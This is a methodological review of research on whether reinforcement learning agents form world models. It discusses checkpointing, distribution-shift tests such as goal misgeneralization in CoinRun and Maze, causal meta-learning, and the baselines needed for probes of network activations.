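All these networks learned from examples the researchers supplied. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour determines what it sees, so its data change as it learns. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, measured reinforcement learning agents throughout training. Their design was inspired by a finding that people from Padua, which has winding streets, used shortcuts more than people from Salt Lake City, which has a grid layout.

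The agent has to reach an invisible target at the far end of a corridor along the top of a square arena. It can always enter the corridor by a long route. A doorway in the middle of the corridor's lower wall is open with probability p in each episode and otherwise closed by a pink wall. All other walls are white. The agent sees the distance and colour of the wall along 12 lines of sight, and it can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It starts each episode at a random place below the corridor and has 200 timesteps to reach the target, which gives a reward of 1.

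Liu and Borisyuk trained each agent with a fixed p, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The network was model-free and had a recurrent layer of 64 units, which carries information from one timestep to the next. At first, the agents moved at random and rarely reached the target, and the length of this phase varied by chance. The researchers therefore measured training from the point when an agent's average episode first fell below 180 timesteps, and trained it for another 6 million timesteps. They saved 36 checkpoints, most of them early, and tested each one from the same 50 starting positions with the doorway open and with it closed.

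They took three measurements in the recurrent layer:

- For place coding, they mapped each unit's average activation across the arena and calculated how much it varied within small neighbourhoods. Less variation means that the unit responds more consistently to location.
- For landmark sensitivity, they took the difference between a unit's map with the doorway closed and its map with the doorway open.
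- For route separation, they compared activations from below the corridor on trips where the agent went on to take the shortcut with those on trips where it took the long route. They paired the activation patterns from the two groups so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. The score is the average distance between partners, divided by the largest distance between any two patterns in the layer.

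### The order in which the encodings appeared

Place coding developed first, improving sharply while the agents were learning the long route and levelling off at the same time as their performance with the doorway closed. The places that the units responded to kept changing, though. As training went on, fewer units responded mainly to the target's corner, and more responded to the area around the corridor's far entrance.

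Landmark sensitivity fell during the same early period, especially in agents with p above 0.1. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the networks at first developed place coding at the expense of other information, and that agents lost less of this information if they often saw the pink wall. Sensitivity then recovered as the agents learned to use the shortcut. Agents with a low p were more sensitive early in training, but agents with a high p were more sensitive by the end. Measuring at only one early or one late checkpoint would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the effect of p.

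Agents took longer to learn to use the shortcut than the long route. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took the shortcut in about half of the episodes where it was open, and agents with p of at least 0.3 took it nearly every time. Route separation rose steadily throughout training. In agents with p = 0.8, it was still rising after shortcut use had levelled off at about 90%, roughly 2 million timesteps into training. The experimenters would have underestimated route separation if they had stopped training when performance stopped improving.

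### Replaying the same actions to every network

Route separation could rise during training without any change in what the network encodes. Early in training, an agent sometimes takes the long route even when the doorway is open, so the pink wall is absent on some of its long-route trips. A well-trained agent takes the long route only when the doorway is closed, so the pink wall is present on all of its long-route trips and none of its shortcut trips. Any network that responds to pink will then show a larger separation.

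Liu and Borisyuk first dealt with this by using only episodes with the doorway open. Separation still increased with skill. But the agents were still choosing their own paths, so their views could differ in other ways. The researchers therefore ran a stricter control, which they call prescribed trajectories:

1. They chose one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time, so that its trips included plenty of both routes.
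2. They recorded its actions.
3. They ran those actions again for every other agent, in place of the actions that the agent would have chosen. The maze has no randomness after the start of an episode, so every network received the same views in the same order.
4. They recorded the activations at each checkpoint and calculated route separation again, using only episodes with the doorway open.

Separation still grew with training, and changes in behaviour can't explain this because the behaviour was identical. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the networks learn to encode the route ahead. But the differences between agents with different values of p shrank or vanished, both in this control and when the researchers used only open-doorway episodes. This result matters more for whether the training environment shapes the encoding, because it means that much of the apparent effect of p came from agents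 behaving differently and therefore seeing different things.

The control also has drawbacks. Liu and Borisyuk warn that fixing the input can weaken an encoding or hide it completely, because a network develops its encodings for the situations its own policy leads to. A network that would have turned towards the doorway may be in an unusual state when the replay takes it elsewhere. The replayed network also doesn't choose the route, so its activations can't separate the trips by its own intentions. They may still separate the trips by direction of travel, because an agent heading for the doorway faces a different way from one heading for the far entrance. Repeating the replay with recordings from several agents would help, as would comparing only moments when the agent is in the same place and facing the same way.

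Landmark sensitivity needs this control at least as much. An agent that uses the shortcut takes different paths through the arena depending on whether the doorway is open or closed, so even a unit that responds only to direction could have a different map in each case. This may partly explain why landmark sensitivity rose late in training, when the agent was also using the shortcut more. Even if the network's activity clearly separated the routes, that would only show that the network distinguishes two kinds of trip, not that it contains information about where each action leads.

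### What the shortcut's probability changes

The value of p is an imperfect measure of variety because raising it changes several things at once. A higher p gives the agent more practice with the shortcut and fewer sightings of the pink wall. In 1,000 episodes, an agent with p = 0.8 gets about 800 with the doorway open, compared with about 100 for an agent with p = 0.1. A higher p also makes the task easier, because an agent that moves at random is more likely to reach the target through an open doorway.

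Variety itself doesn't rise steadily with p. One way to measure it is entropy, the average amount of information in learning whether the doorway is open:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, 1 bit at p = 0.5, and 0.72 bits at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. Agents learned to use the shortcut faster the higher p was, and Liu and Borisyuk thought that agents with p = 0.2 might need more training to become fully optimal. The amount of practice with the open doorway explains this better than variety does. If variety determined how fast they learned, agents with p = 0.5 should have learned fastest, and agents with p = 0.2 should have done as well as those with p = 0.8.

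Another problem is that the pink wall disappears exactly when the doorway opens. A unit that seems sensitive to the landmark might respond to its colour or to the longer line of sight through the gap. The study also has no held-out environments, because it used only two mazes and the agents trained on both.

A better test of variety would keep p at 0.5 and change the number of places where the doorway can be. With one, four or sixteen equally likely places, the entropy is 1, 3 or 5 bits, while the doorway is open equally often. The experimenter could keep some places out of training and test on them. The routes should be about equally long on average in each condition, so that the task doesn't become easier.

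The measurements are still useful as a guide to method. The study shows that different encodings can develop on different schedules within one agent, and that at least one can fall before it rises.

### Spacing the checkpoints

Performance and encodings usually change fastest at the start, so checkpoints should be closest together there. A simple rule is to increase the training time by a constant factor from each checkpoint to the next. With 36 checkpoints between 10,000 and 6 million timesteps, that factor is about 1.2. Evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 170,000 timesteps apart and could easily miss a short dip.

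Spacing checkpoints by a constant factor leaves the last two a million timesteps apart. A few extra checkpoints late in training would help show when a slow change such as memorisation begins. At least some runs in every condition should also continue well past the point where performance levels off. The experiments with Markov chains suggest that memorisation may take much longer to appear when there are more environments, so runs of equal length can make variety seem to prevent a decline that it only delays.

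Every checkpoint should be tested on the same levels from the same starting positions. An experimenter who wants to study one checkpoint more closely should fix the rule for choosing it in advance or choose it using a separate set of levels. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score and then reporting that score exaggerates how well the agent generalises. Each seed should be plotted as a separate curve, since the average can look gradual even when each run changes suddenly at a different time.

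### Aligning runs by steps or by performance

Comparing agents after the same number of timesteps shows what each training condition produces for the same amount of experience, but it mixes agents at different stages of learning. Liu and Borisyuk reduced this variation by counting timesteps from the first signs of success, and they report that the length of the earlier period had no influence on later learning. However, agents with a low p tended to take longer to reach that point, so shifting the starting point removes a real effect of the condition from the comparison and gives those agents more training in total. A study that shifts its learning curves this way should therefore publish the unshifted curves too.

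Comparing agents at equal performance instead tests whether equally competent agents differ internally. When Liu and Borisyuk plotted landmark sensitivity against shortcut use, agents with close to 100% use had similarly high sensitivity whatever their p. The training condition may therefore have affected this encoding mainly by changing how soon the agents became competent. Competence and encoding can be hard to separate in other games as well. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) found that their score for a concept in the survival game Crafter rises when the agent starts to succeed at the matching achievement.

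Comparing agents at equal performance can also mislead. An agent with p = 0.1 reaches the point of using the shortcut half the time at the end of its training, whereas an agent with p = 0.8 reaches the same score early, while it is still changing quickly. A network that generalises and later memorises can reach the same score on new levels twice, once as the score rises and once as it falls, using different circuits each time. The experimenter has to say which of the two moments the comparison uses, and whether the score comes from training levels or new ones.

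A study of variety can usefully use the same checkpoints to compare agents both after equal training and at equal performance. If agents with more varied training have a better world model after equal training but not at equal performance, variety probably helped by making them competent sooner. If they still have a better world model at equal performance on new levels, the case is stronger that variety changed how they solve the task.

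## Testing under changed conditions

Agents that score equally on new levels may still have learned different things, and changing the test in other ways can reveal the difference. An experimenter can change the environment's appearance, its layout, its rules (the effects of actions) or the agent's goal. To interpret the result, the experimenter needs to predict beforehand how agents with and without a world model would behave.

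### Four kinds of shift

Suppose three agents play Maze. One has a world model, one replays memorised moves, and one follows the left-hand wall.

If the experimenter repaints the walls, the agent with memorised moves does as well as before in its familiar mazes, because it never needed to look at the walls. The agent with the world model and the wall-follower may both fail because they can no longer tell what is a wall. A change of appearance therefore mainly tests perception, and it can make the agent with the world model wrongly appear worse than the one with memorised moves.

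An agent that relies on memorised moves fails in a new layout. A wall-follower can be told apart from an agent with a world model by the detours it takes. The Sokoban tests also changed the layout, by adding boxes.

When the rules change, all three agents may fail at first. If "left" and "right" swap, an agent with a perfect model of the old controls will walk the wrong way. An agent capable of environment learning should work out the new controls within a few moves and then use them everywhere, including in corridors it hasn't visited. A network with fixed weights and no memory can't do this, however good its model of the old rules. The experimenter should therefore let the agent try things out and plot its performance within each episode. Alternatively, the experimenter can tell the agent what has changed, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes low regret under known shifts.

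A new goal is a good test if the agent receives its goal as an input. An agent with a world model can then head for a marked square as easily as for the cheese, while memorised routes to the cheese are useless. If nobody tells the agent about the new goal, a world model doesn't help, because it predicts the results of moves, not which results earn a reward.

Any of these changes can also occur during training, where it is part of the environmental variety. Suppose one group of agents trains with varied friction and another with constant friction, and both are then tested on a new friction value. The first group may do better only because it has practised with similar values. A more informative test uses a change that neither group has met, such as a new combination of friction and slope.

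### Causal links that never appeared in training

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test with changing rules. The researchers used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network with a memory on systems of five variables. Each variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus a little noise. Each of the ten possible links had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. The researchers excluded 12 random systems and all relabelled versions of them from training, 408 in total.

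The agent faced a different system in each episode. In the main version, in each of four steps, it could set one variable to 5 and see the values of the others, except one that always stayed hidden. The environment then set one variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0.

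The researchers compared the agents with a baseline that used all the correlations in a system but no causal information. Suppose A raises B one for one, and both have the same amount of noise. If we observe B at −5, A is probably low too, at about −2.5. If we set B to −5, A stays near 0. The baseline predicts −2.5 in both cases. One agent could only observe, but could choose which variable it would observe at 5. It earned significantly more reward than the baseline, but only when the variable in the final question had a cause of its own, which is when observing and setting give different answers.

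Agents that could set variables clearly outperformed this observing agent when the variable in question shared a hidden cause with another. Observation alone can't always resolve such cases. These selective gains are better evidence than a high average score because they appear where causal information should matter. The researchers trained eight copies of each agent, and the main types ranked in the same order in systems of six variables.

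Still, the held-out systems were fairly similar to the training systems. Each of their links had also occurred in training, and links could run only from an earlier variable to a later one, so the agents may have learned the direction of causation during training instead of inferring it for each new system. A simple rule also works almost perfectly for agents that can set variables. The agent remembers what happened when it set the variable in question to 5, and picks whichever variable was lowest then. The study had no baseline that used this rule.

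*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a review, cites the study as evidence that model-based reasoning can emerge inside a network when it is useful. This slightly overstates the finding, because the simple rule requires hardly any reasoning about causes. It does require a record of what each action did, which is a small world model in the sense used here.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, held out a causal link and compared their agents with rules of this kind. Their systems also had five variables, A to E, but the causal order was random. D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test. The agent had five steps for experiments, in which it could set variables to −4 or 4, and then had to make E as large as possible. In the hardest version, the right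 answer was to act on D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design gave it no built-in tendency to treat D like the others.

The agents earned close to the best possible reward. The researchers compared their choices with four simpler strategies:

- repeating the action that had given E its highest value
- repeating the action that had changed E the most, with the sign reversed if E had fallen
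- acting on the variable with the steepest statistical relationship to E
- doing the same after controlling for the other variables

The agents' choices matched the optimal strategy significantly more closely than any of these. Agents that could not experiment did much worse, even when they could watch the variables. In another test, agents trained on linear systems still earned over 75% of the optimal reward in nonlinear ones.

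Lampinen and colleagues also varied the number of causal structures in training. Agents trained on 1,277 structures generalised well. Those trained on 428 generalised less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly and showed signs of overfitting as training continued. This supports the claim that variety matters, but the researchers made the smaller sets by forbidding more kinds of link, so those sets also covered a narrower range of structures. Training agents on 195 structures drawn at random from the 1,277 would separate the effect of number from the effect of range.

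These agents learned by imitating an expert that worked out the causes and used them to plan. The study therefore shows that a network can learn to discover and use a causal link it has never encountered, but it doesn't show that reward alone would teach a network to do this. The researchers didn't look inside the networks to see how the agents stored the results of their experiments.

### A coin in a new place

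In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. They were the first to find that such agents tend to run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

This failure doesn't show that the agents lacked a world model. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains, touching an obstacle in CoinRun kills the player at once, so reaching the end of an unfamiliar level takes skill. The agents kept that skill but pursued the wrong target. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so nothing indicated which one earned the reward. An agent that could predict the result of every jump might still run past the coin, but an agent might also reach the end by reflex alone.

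Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Training on 100,000 different layouts had not taught the agents to go for the coin, but placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000, made them much more likely to do so. Larger shares helped more. The agents also don't need to see the full range of positions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level during testing.

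An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a baseline matters. A standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline. Even this small excess may have come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which would keep it alive long enough to hit more coins by accident.

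The agent's value estimate was a poor guide to what the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through each time, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, whereas Hilton and colleagues had found features that responded to coins and raised the estimate. The two teams used different networks, so both findings could be right. Either way, an experimenter should not assume that the part of a network that estimates value has learned the same thing as the part that chooses moves.

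An agent may learn the wrong goal even when its training includes some exceptions. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of the available reward on average, but it may lose everything on those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with nearly the best average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, while an agent that comes close to minimising its worst expected regret can't. In randomly generated gridworlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued wrong goals. Methods that use regret to select training levels were more robust, though they didn't always find a policy that minimised worst expected regret. Two training sets with equal variety can therefore have different effects if one training method returns more often to the levels that expose a wrong goal.

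### Mazes with the cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in Maze. Agents trained with the cheese in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. As the researchers expanded the region around the corner where the cheese could appear in training, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

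Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 15 of these agents, whose regions ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares, and concentrated on the one with the 5 × 5 region. Because the mazes have no loops, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same up to one square and never meet again after it. An agent that goes to the corner from that square won't pass the cheese on the way, so the result is less ambiguous than in CoinRun.

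The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged and the cheese was outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Whether it did so depended partly on three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the point where the routes diverged to the cheese, and the number of steps from that point to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to reach the cheese. A statistical model using only these distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent evidently had at least two targets, and the maze influenced which one it pursued.

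The number of steps is the most interesting of the three for a world model. In a separate post on the statistics, Peli Grietzer reports that the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The agent then became less likely to make its first move towards the cheese. The team looked at the first move because a longer path also gives an agent more chances to go astray. The edits were informal, but if the result holds up, the network must carry some information about the length of a route through the walls, as well as about where the cheese is in the picture.

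The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese has its own effect is weaker. Measured from the point where the routes split, straight-line distance and the number of steps to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The effect would be worth confirming, because an agent that simply weighed a distant reward against a near one should respond to the number of steps, not the straight-line distance.

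The cheese's distance from the corner was a better predictor than either. A member of the team who comments as monte m mapped the agent's success by the cheese's position. Success was nearly perfect inside the 5 × 5 region and fell off unevenly outside it, though the map alone can't show that distance was the cause. The agent is unlikely to be failing because it doesn't register the cheese, since Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the network that track the cheese's location.

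Enlarging the region both adds possible positions for the cheese and puts some of them further from the corner. An experimenter could separate these two changes by training another agent with 25 possible positions scattered over the whole maze. If that agent nearly always found the cheese in new positions, the spread of the positions would matter more than their number.

### Reading success and failure

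An agent can succeed under changed conditions by relying on a feature that happens to carry over. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the researchers had intended the gem to be the new target and left out the red line, the agent would have seemed to adapt when it was only following the colour. To detect this, a test has to include a non-target object that shares the suspected feature.

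Extra information in training can settle such ambiguities. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture. Agents that also had to predict explanations mentioning only shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three. An agent's behaviour under a shift can therefore change greatly even when the variety of its environments stays the same.

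Failure under changed conditions is just as ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where only opening chests earned a reward. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which suggests it had learned the wrong goal. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it already held. It may have failed to predict that no move would reach them, or failed to distinguish them from keys it could collect. Agents can also fail for lack of exploration. Lampinen and colleagues' agents did badly when they couldn't experiment, because they had no way to find out how the new system worked.

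| What changed | Result | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance: yellow gem or red line in place of a yellow line | Gem chosen 89% of the time | The agent follows colour; the result says nothing about its world model |
| Layout: more keys than chests | The agent collects surplus keys | The agent has learned the wrong goal, and possibly misreads the screen |
| Rules: D now affects E | Close to the best reward | The agent discovers the link by experiment and uses it; how it stores the link is unknown |
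| Goal: coin moved, agent not told | The agent runs to the end of the level | The agent is still capable and has a different target |
| Goal: cheese outside the training region, agent not told | Cheese reached in 71.4% of mazes | The agent has several targets; its choice may reflect the length of the route |

Langosco and colleagues also propose a measure of whether a failing agent is still pursuing a goal. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with the path's probability if the agent were a simple device that reacts only to the square in front of it. In a 20 × 20 gridworld, paths to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while aimless paths scored 0.07. The researchers scripted these paths, so they tested the measure but not trained agents. The simple devices are also a weak comparison, and a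 wall-follower with a little memory might well be classified as a goal-seeker.

Further tests can narrow down the cause of a failure. If an agent fails in a new layout with the coin moved, the experimenter can put the coin back without changing the layout. If the agent then succeeds, this suggests that the goal was the problem. If it still fails, restoring the familiar colours tests its perception, and adding a few unscored timesteps before the task begins tests whether it needed more time to explore. An agent that received its goal as an input in training and still fails all of these tests is much more likely to lack an adequate world model.

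## Probes: what the network encodes

A probe is trained to predict a fact about the environment from a network's activations, which lets an experimenter look for a world model inside the network instead of inferring one from behaviour. It is hard to be sure that a good score reflects what the agent's network has learned, because the fact may be visible in the agent's input, or the probe may have learned to compute it.

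### The procedure

Suppose an agent with a memory moves through mazes whose floors differ in friction, which it cannot see. An experimenter wants to know whether the agent's network encodes how far the agent would slide after a push.

1. Choose the fact. Here it is the distance the agent would slide if it pushed off to the left now. To get the labels, the experimenter copies the simulator's state at each timestep, makes the push in the copy and measures the slide. This gives a label even where the agent would never push left.
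2. Choose the layers. It is safest to record all of them, including the memory, because a fact can be easy to read in one layer and unreadable in the next.
3. Split the data by environment. Of 100 mazes that the agent has never seen, 70 might go to training the probe, 15 to choosing the layer and the probe's settings, and 15 to the final score. If the experimenter splits by timestep instead, almost every test picture has a near-copy in the training data, and the probe can score well by remembering the maze.
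4. Train a linear probe, which predicts a weighted sum of the activations, and a non-linear one, which is usually a small network.
5. Score both probes on the 15 mazes kept for the end, and compare the scores with baselines.

If the linear probe succeeds, the network's next layer could read the fact just as easily. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the network may encode the fact in a more complicated way, or the probe may be doing a calculation that the network never does. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe trained on enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

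An agent trained on 100 mazes might encode sliding distances only in those mazes, so the procedure is worth repeating on them.

### Facts about what follows an action

Most probes read the present state of the environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board. Richens and colleagues point out that such a probe recovers a representation of states, not the environment's dynamics. The present state may also be visible in the input, as the walls are in Maze. A test for a world model should therefore use the result of an action as the probe's label.

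In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA, a network with 7 billion parameters that controls a robot arm and learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. The scene hardly changes in one timestep, so a probe could predict the next picture well by repeating the present one. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict the difference between the embedding of the present picture and that of a later one. A picture's embedding is the list of numbers that the network first converts it into. The best probes with access to the network's activations explained 9% to 18% of the variance in this difference after one timestep, depending on the set of tasks, and 52% to 67% after 30 timesteps. They always did better than probes on the present embedding alone.

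However, the activations probably also contain the network's next action, which the embedding doesn't. A probe on the activations could itself have learned how a command to move left shifts the picture. A fairer baseline would give the probe both the embedding and the chosen action.

A similar problem affects any label that depends on rules that never change. In ordinary mazes, a step into an open square always succeeds, so a probe can learn this rule during its own training and needs only the positions of the mouse and the walls from the network. Friction that differs between mazes is a better target. The probe's weights are the same for every maze, so information about a particular maze's friction has to come from the activations. Probes are therefore more informative when the environments differ in their dynamics than when they differ only in layout.

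### Scores that a probe has to beat

Suppose a probe predicts with 90% accuracy whether a step to the left will move the mouse. If another probe gets 88% from the picture alone, the network's activations have added only two percentage points. With 15 test mazes, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the picture alone gave 55%, the same 90% would be impressive. The share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes is

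(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy),

which is 0.17 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. For an agent with a memory, the baseline probe should also receive the recent observations and actions. Otherwise it can't work out the friction from the agent's last few slides, although the network's memory may contain a plain record of them.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) includes a real example from the Atari game Breakout. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions explain, so a perfect probe scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. A linear probe on one network's activations scored 0.9994 for the position of the player's paddle, but a linear probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989. The network's near-perfect score is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about the paddle.

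Another baseline is a probe on an untrained network of the same architecture. Random weights scramble a picture without destroying the information in it, so a probe can often read facts from a network that has learned nothing. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, probed networks for facts such as the positions of objects in 22 games. They scored the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how many cases of each label a probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label. In Breakout, always guessing the most common label scored 0.17, a probe on an untrained network scored 0.51, and a probe on their best network trained without labels scored 0.88. Nearly half of the improvement over guessing required no training of the network.

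The experimenter should also train a probe on shuffled labels. Labels at neighbouring timesteps are usually related, so it is better to swap whole label sequences between episodes than to shuffle single timesteps. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this method on sequence tasks. In one with two equally likely answers, the average scores with swapped labels were between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the true labels scored at least 99.97%. Swapping whole sequences also preserves timing, so it shows how much a probe can guess from the timestep alone. In Maze, for example, a successful agent tends to be closer to the cheese later in an episode.

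Hewitt and Liang designed a control that measures how well a probe can memorise. They probed a language network called ELMo for each word's part of speech. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

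| Probe | True labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe's 97.3% is much weaker evidence, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. A maze experiment could use the same control by giving each maze a random label. A probe can't predict the random label of a maze it wasn't trained on, so testing it on held-out mazes already prevents it from scoring well by memorising mazes. Random labels are still a useful control for features that recur in many mazes, such as wall textures.

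Selectivity isn't an entirely safe measure of whether a network encodes a fact, although *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on the inner workings of networks, takes high selectivity as a sign that it does. Accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one. An agent trained on 100 mazes, for instance, may encode very clearly which maze it is in. A probe would then learn random maze labels easily and have low selectivity, even if the network encoded the dynamics as well as any other. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on both the real and the random labels, not just the difference.

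### Linear and non-linear probes

Zhang compared linear and non-linear probes on two networks trained to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each picture into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next picture by removing noise in steps. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong and probed every layer. This table gives the R² for Breakout, using the best layer of each network:

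| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
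| DIAMOND, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The linear probes did nearly as well as the non-linear ones, and in Pong the gap was never more than 0.03. The choice of layer made a much bigger difference. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and a non-linear probe scored 0.91. An experimenter who tried only a linear probe there would have concluded that the network no longer encoded that position.

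The comparison with the baselines shows that the networks make the ball's position easier to read, but not that they add information about it. The baseline probes scored below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average, so they had fitted noise. This happens easily with at least 4,096 pixel values and only 8,000 training frames. The ball is visible in the picture, and a better-tuned probe on the pixels would probably find it.

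The ball's position describes a single frame rather than the game's dynamics. Probes on the part of IRIS that only compresses the picture already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer, which does the predicting, scored just 0.02 higher. Zhang acknowledges that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about change over time. A more useful label would be where the ball will go if the paddle moves left. Zhang also shifted the activations along the directions the probes had found, and IRIS's predictions changed more as the shift grew. A large enough shift in any direction might have the same effect, so this test needs random directions for comparison.

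Linear and non-linear probes differed far more in a study of a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid with walls, a goal and its own position, and had it choose one step at a time. Each probe received the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, and predicted what was in that square. On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe was right for 75.7% of squares and a linear one for 39.1%. They conclude that the network encodes the map non-linearly.

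The design of the linear probe could explain much of this gap. The probe adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so a change in the activations raises or lowers the score for "wall" by the same amount in every square. It therefore can't reproduce a map, even if the network encodes each square linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

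The 75.7% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, and overall accuracy is a poor measure here. In the example grids in the study's prompts, every square along the edge is a wall. If this is true of all the grids, a rule could label the edge as wall and everything else as open without using the network's activations. It would be right for about 98% of the squares in an 11 × 11 grid without inner walls, and for about 72% if the grid were a maze of narrow corridors without loops. The probe may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers balanced the kinds of square in its training data, which led it to label too many squares as the agent or the goal.

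There is better evidence that the network encodes the positions of the agent and the goal. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the probe's best guesses were less than two squares off on average. Always guessing the centre would be about 6.5 squares off on average if the positions were evenly spread. The researchers took the activations from words that are the same in every prompt, so the network must have carried the information there from the drawing. But an untrained transformer also mixes information from earlier words into later ones, and the study didn't test one for comparison. It also had no raw-input or shuffled-label baseline for the map.

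The results also depended on when activations were recorded. The model writes out some reasoning before each move. The map's accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while a separate probe's accuracy in predicting the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An experimenter who recorded activations only after the reasoning would have underestimated how much the network had encoded about the grid. However, a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the chosen action never changed in 456 runs.

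### Position outside the agent's view

In the Atari and grid-world studies, the input already contained most of the facts that the probes decoded. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses an environment called ForageWorld, which is a harder test because the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around itself in an arena of 96 × 96 squares. The agent has to find food and water and avoid predators, and a program generates a new arena for every episode. The researchers trained model-free agents with a recurrent layer of 512 units for 3 billion timesteps.

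Linear probes then used the recurrent layer's activations at one timestep to predict the agent's past and future positions relative to its current one. For up to 50 to 100 timesteps in either direction, the probes were more accurate than a baseline that used the average displacement. The researchers take this as evidence of memory and planning in agents without an explicit world model.

But the main agents were also trained to output their position relative to the start, with the true position as the target. When the researchers removed this extra task, the probes' scores fell to chance. Reward alone, even with a new arena in every episode, did not produce a representation of position that a linear probe could read. This is evidence against the idea that varied layouts are enough to produce a world model, at least one that tracks position in this form. The evidence is not decisive, because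 a non-linear probe might have found more, and the agents without the extra task also did worse in large arenas.

Predicting the agent's future position is also a weaker test than it seems. These agents often returned to their starting point, so a probe that can decode the agent's current position can partly predict its later position. To test for a world model, an experimenter could choose a sequence of moves and train the probe to predict where those moves would take the agent.

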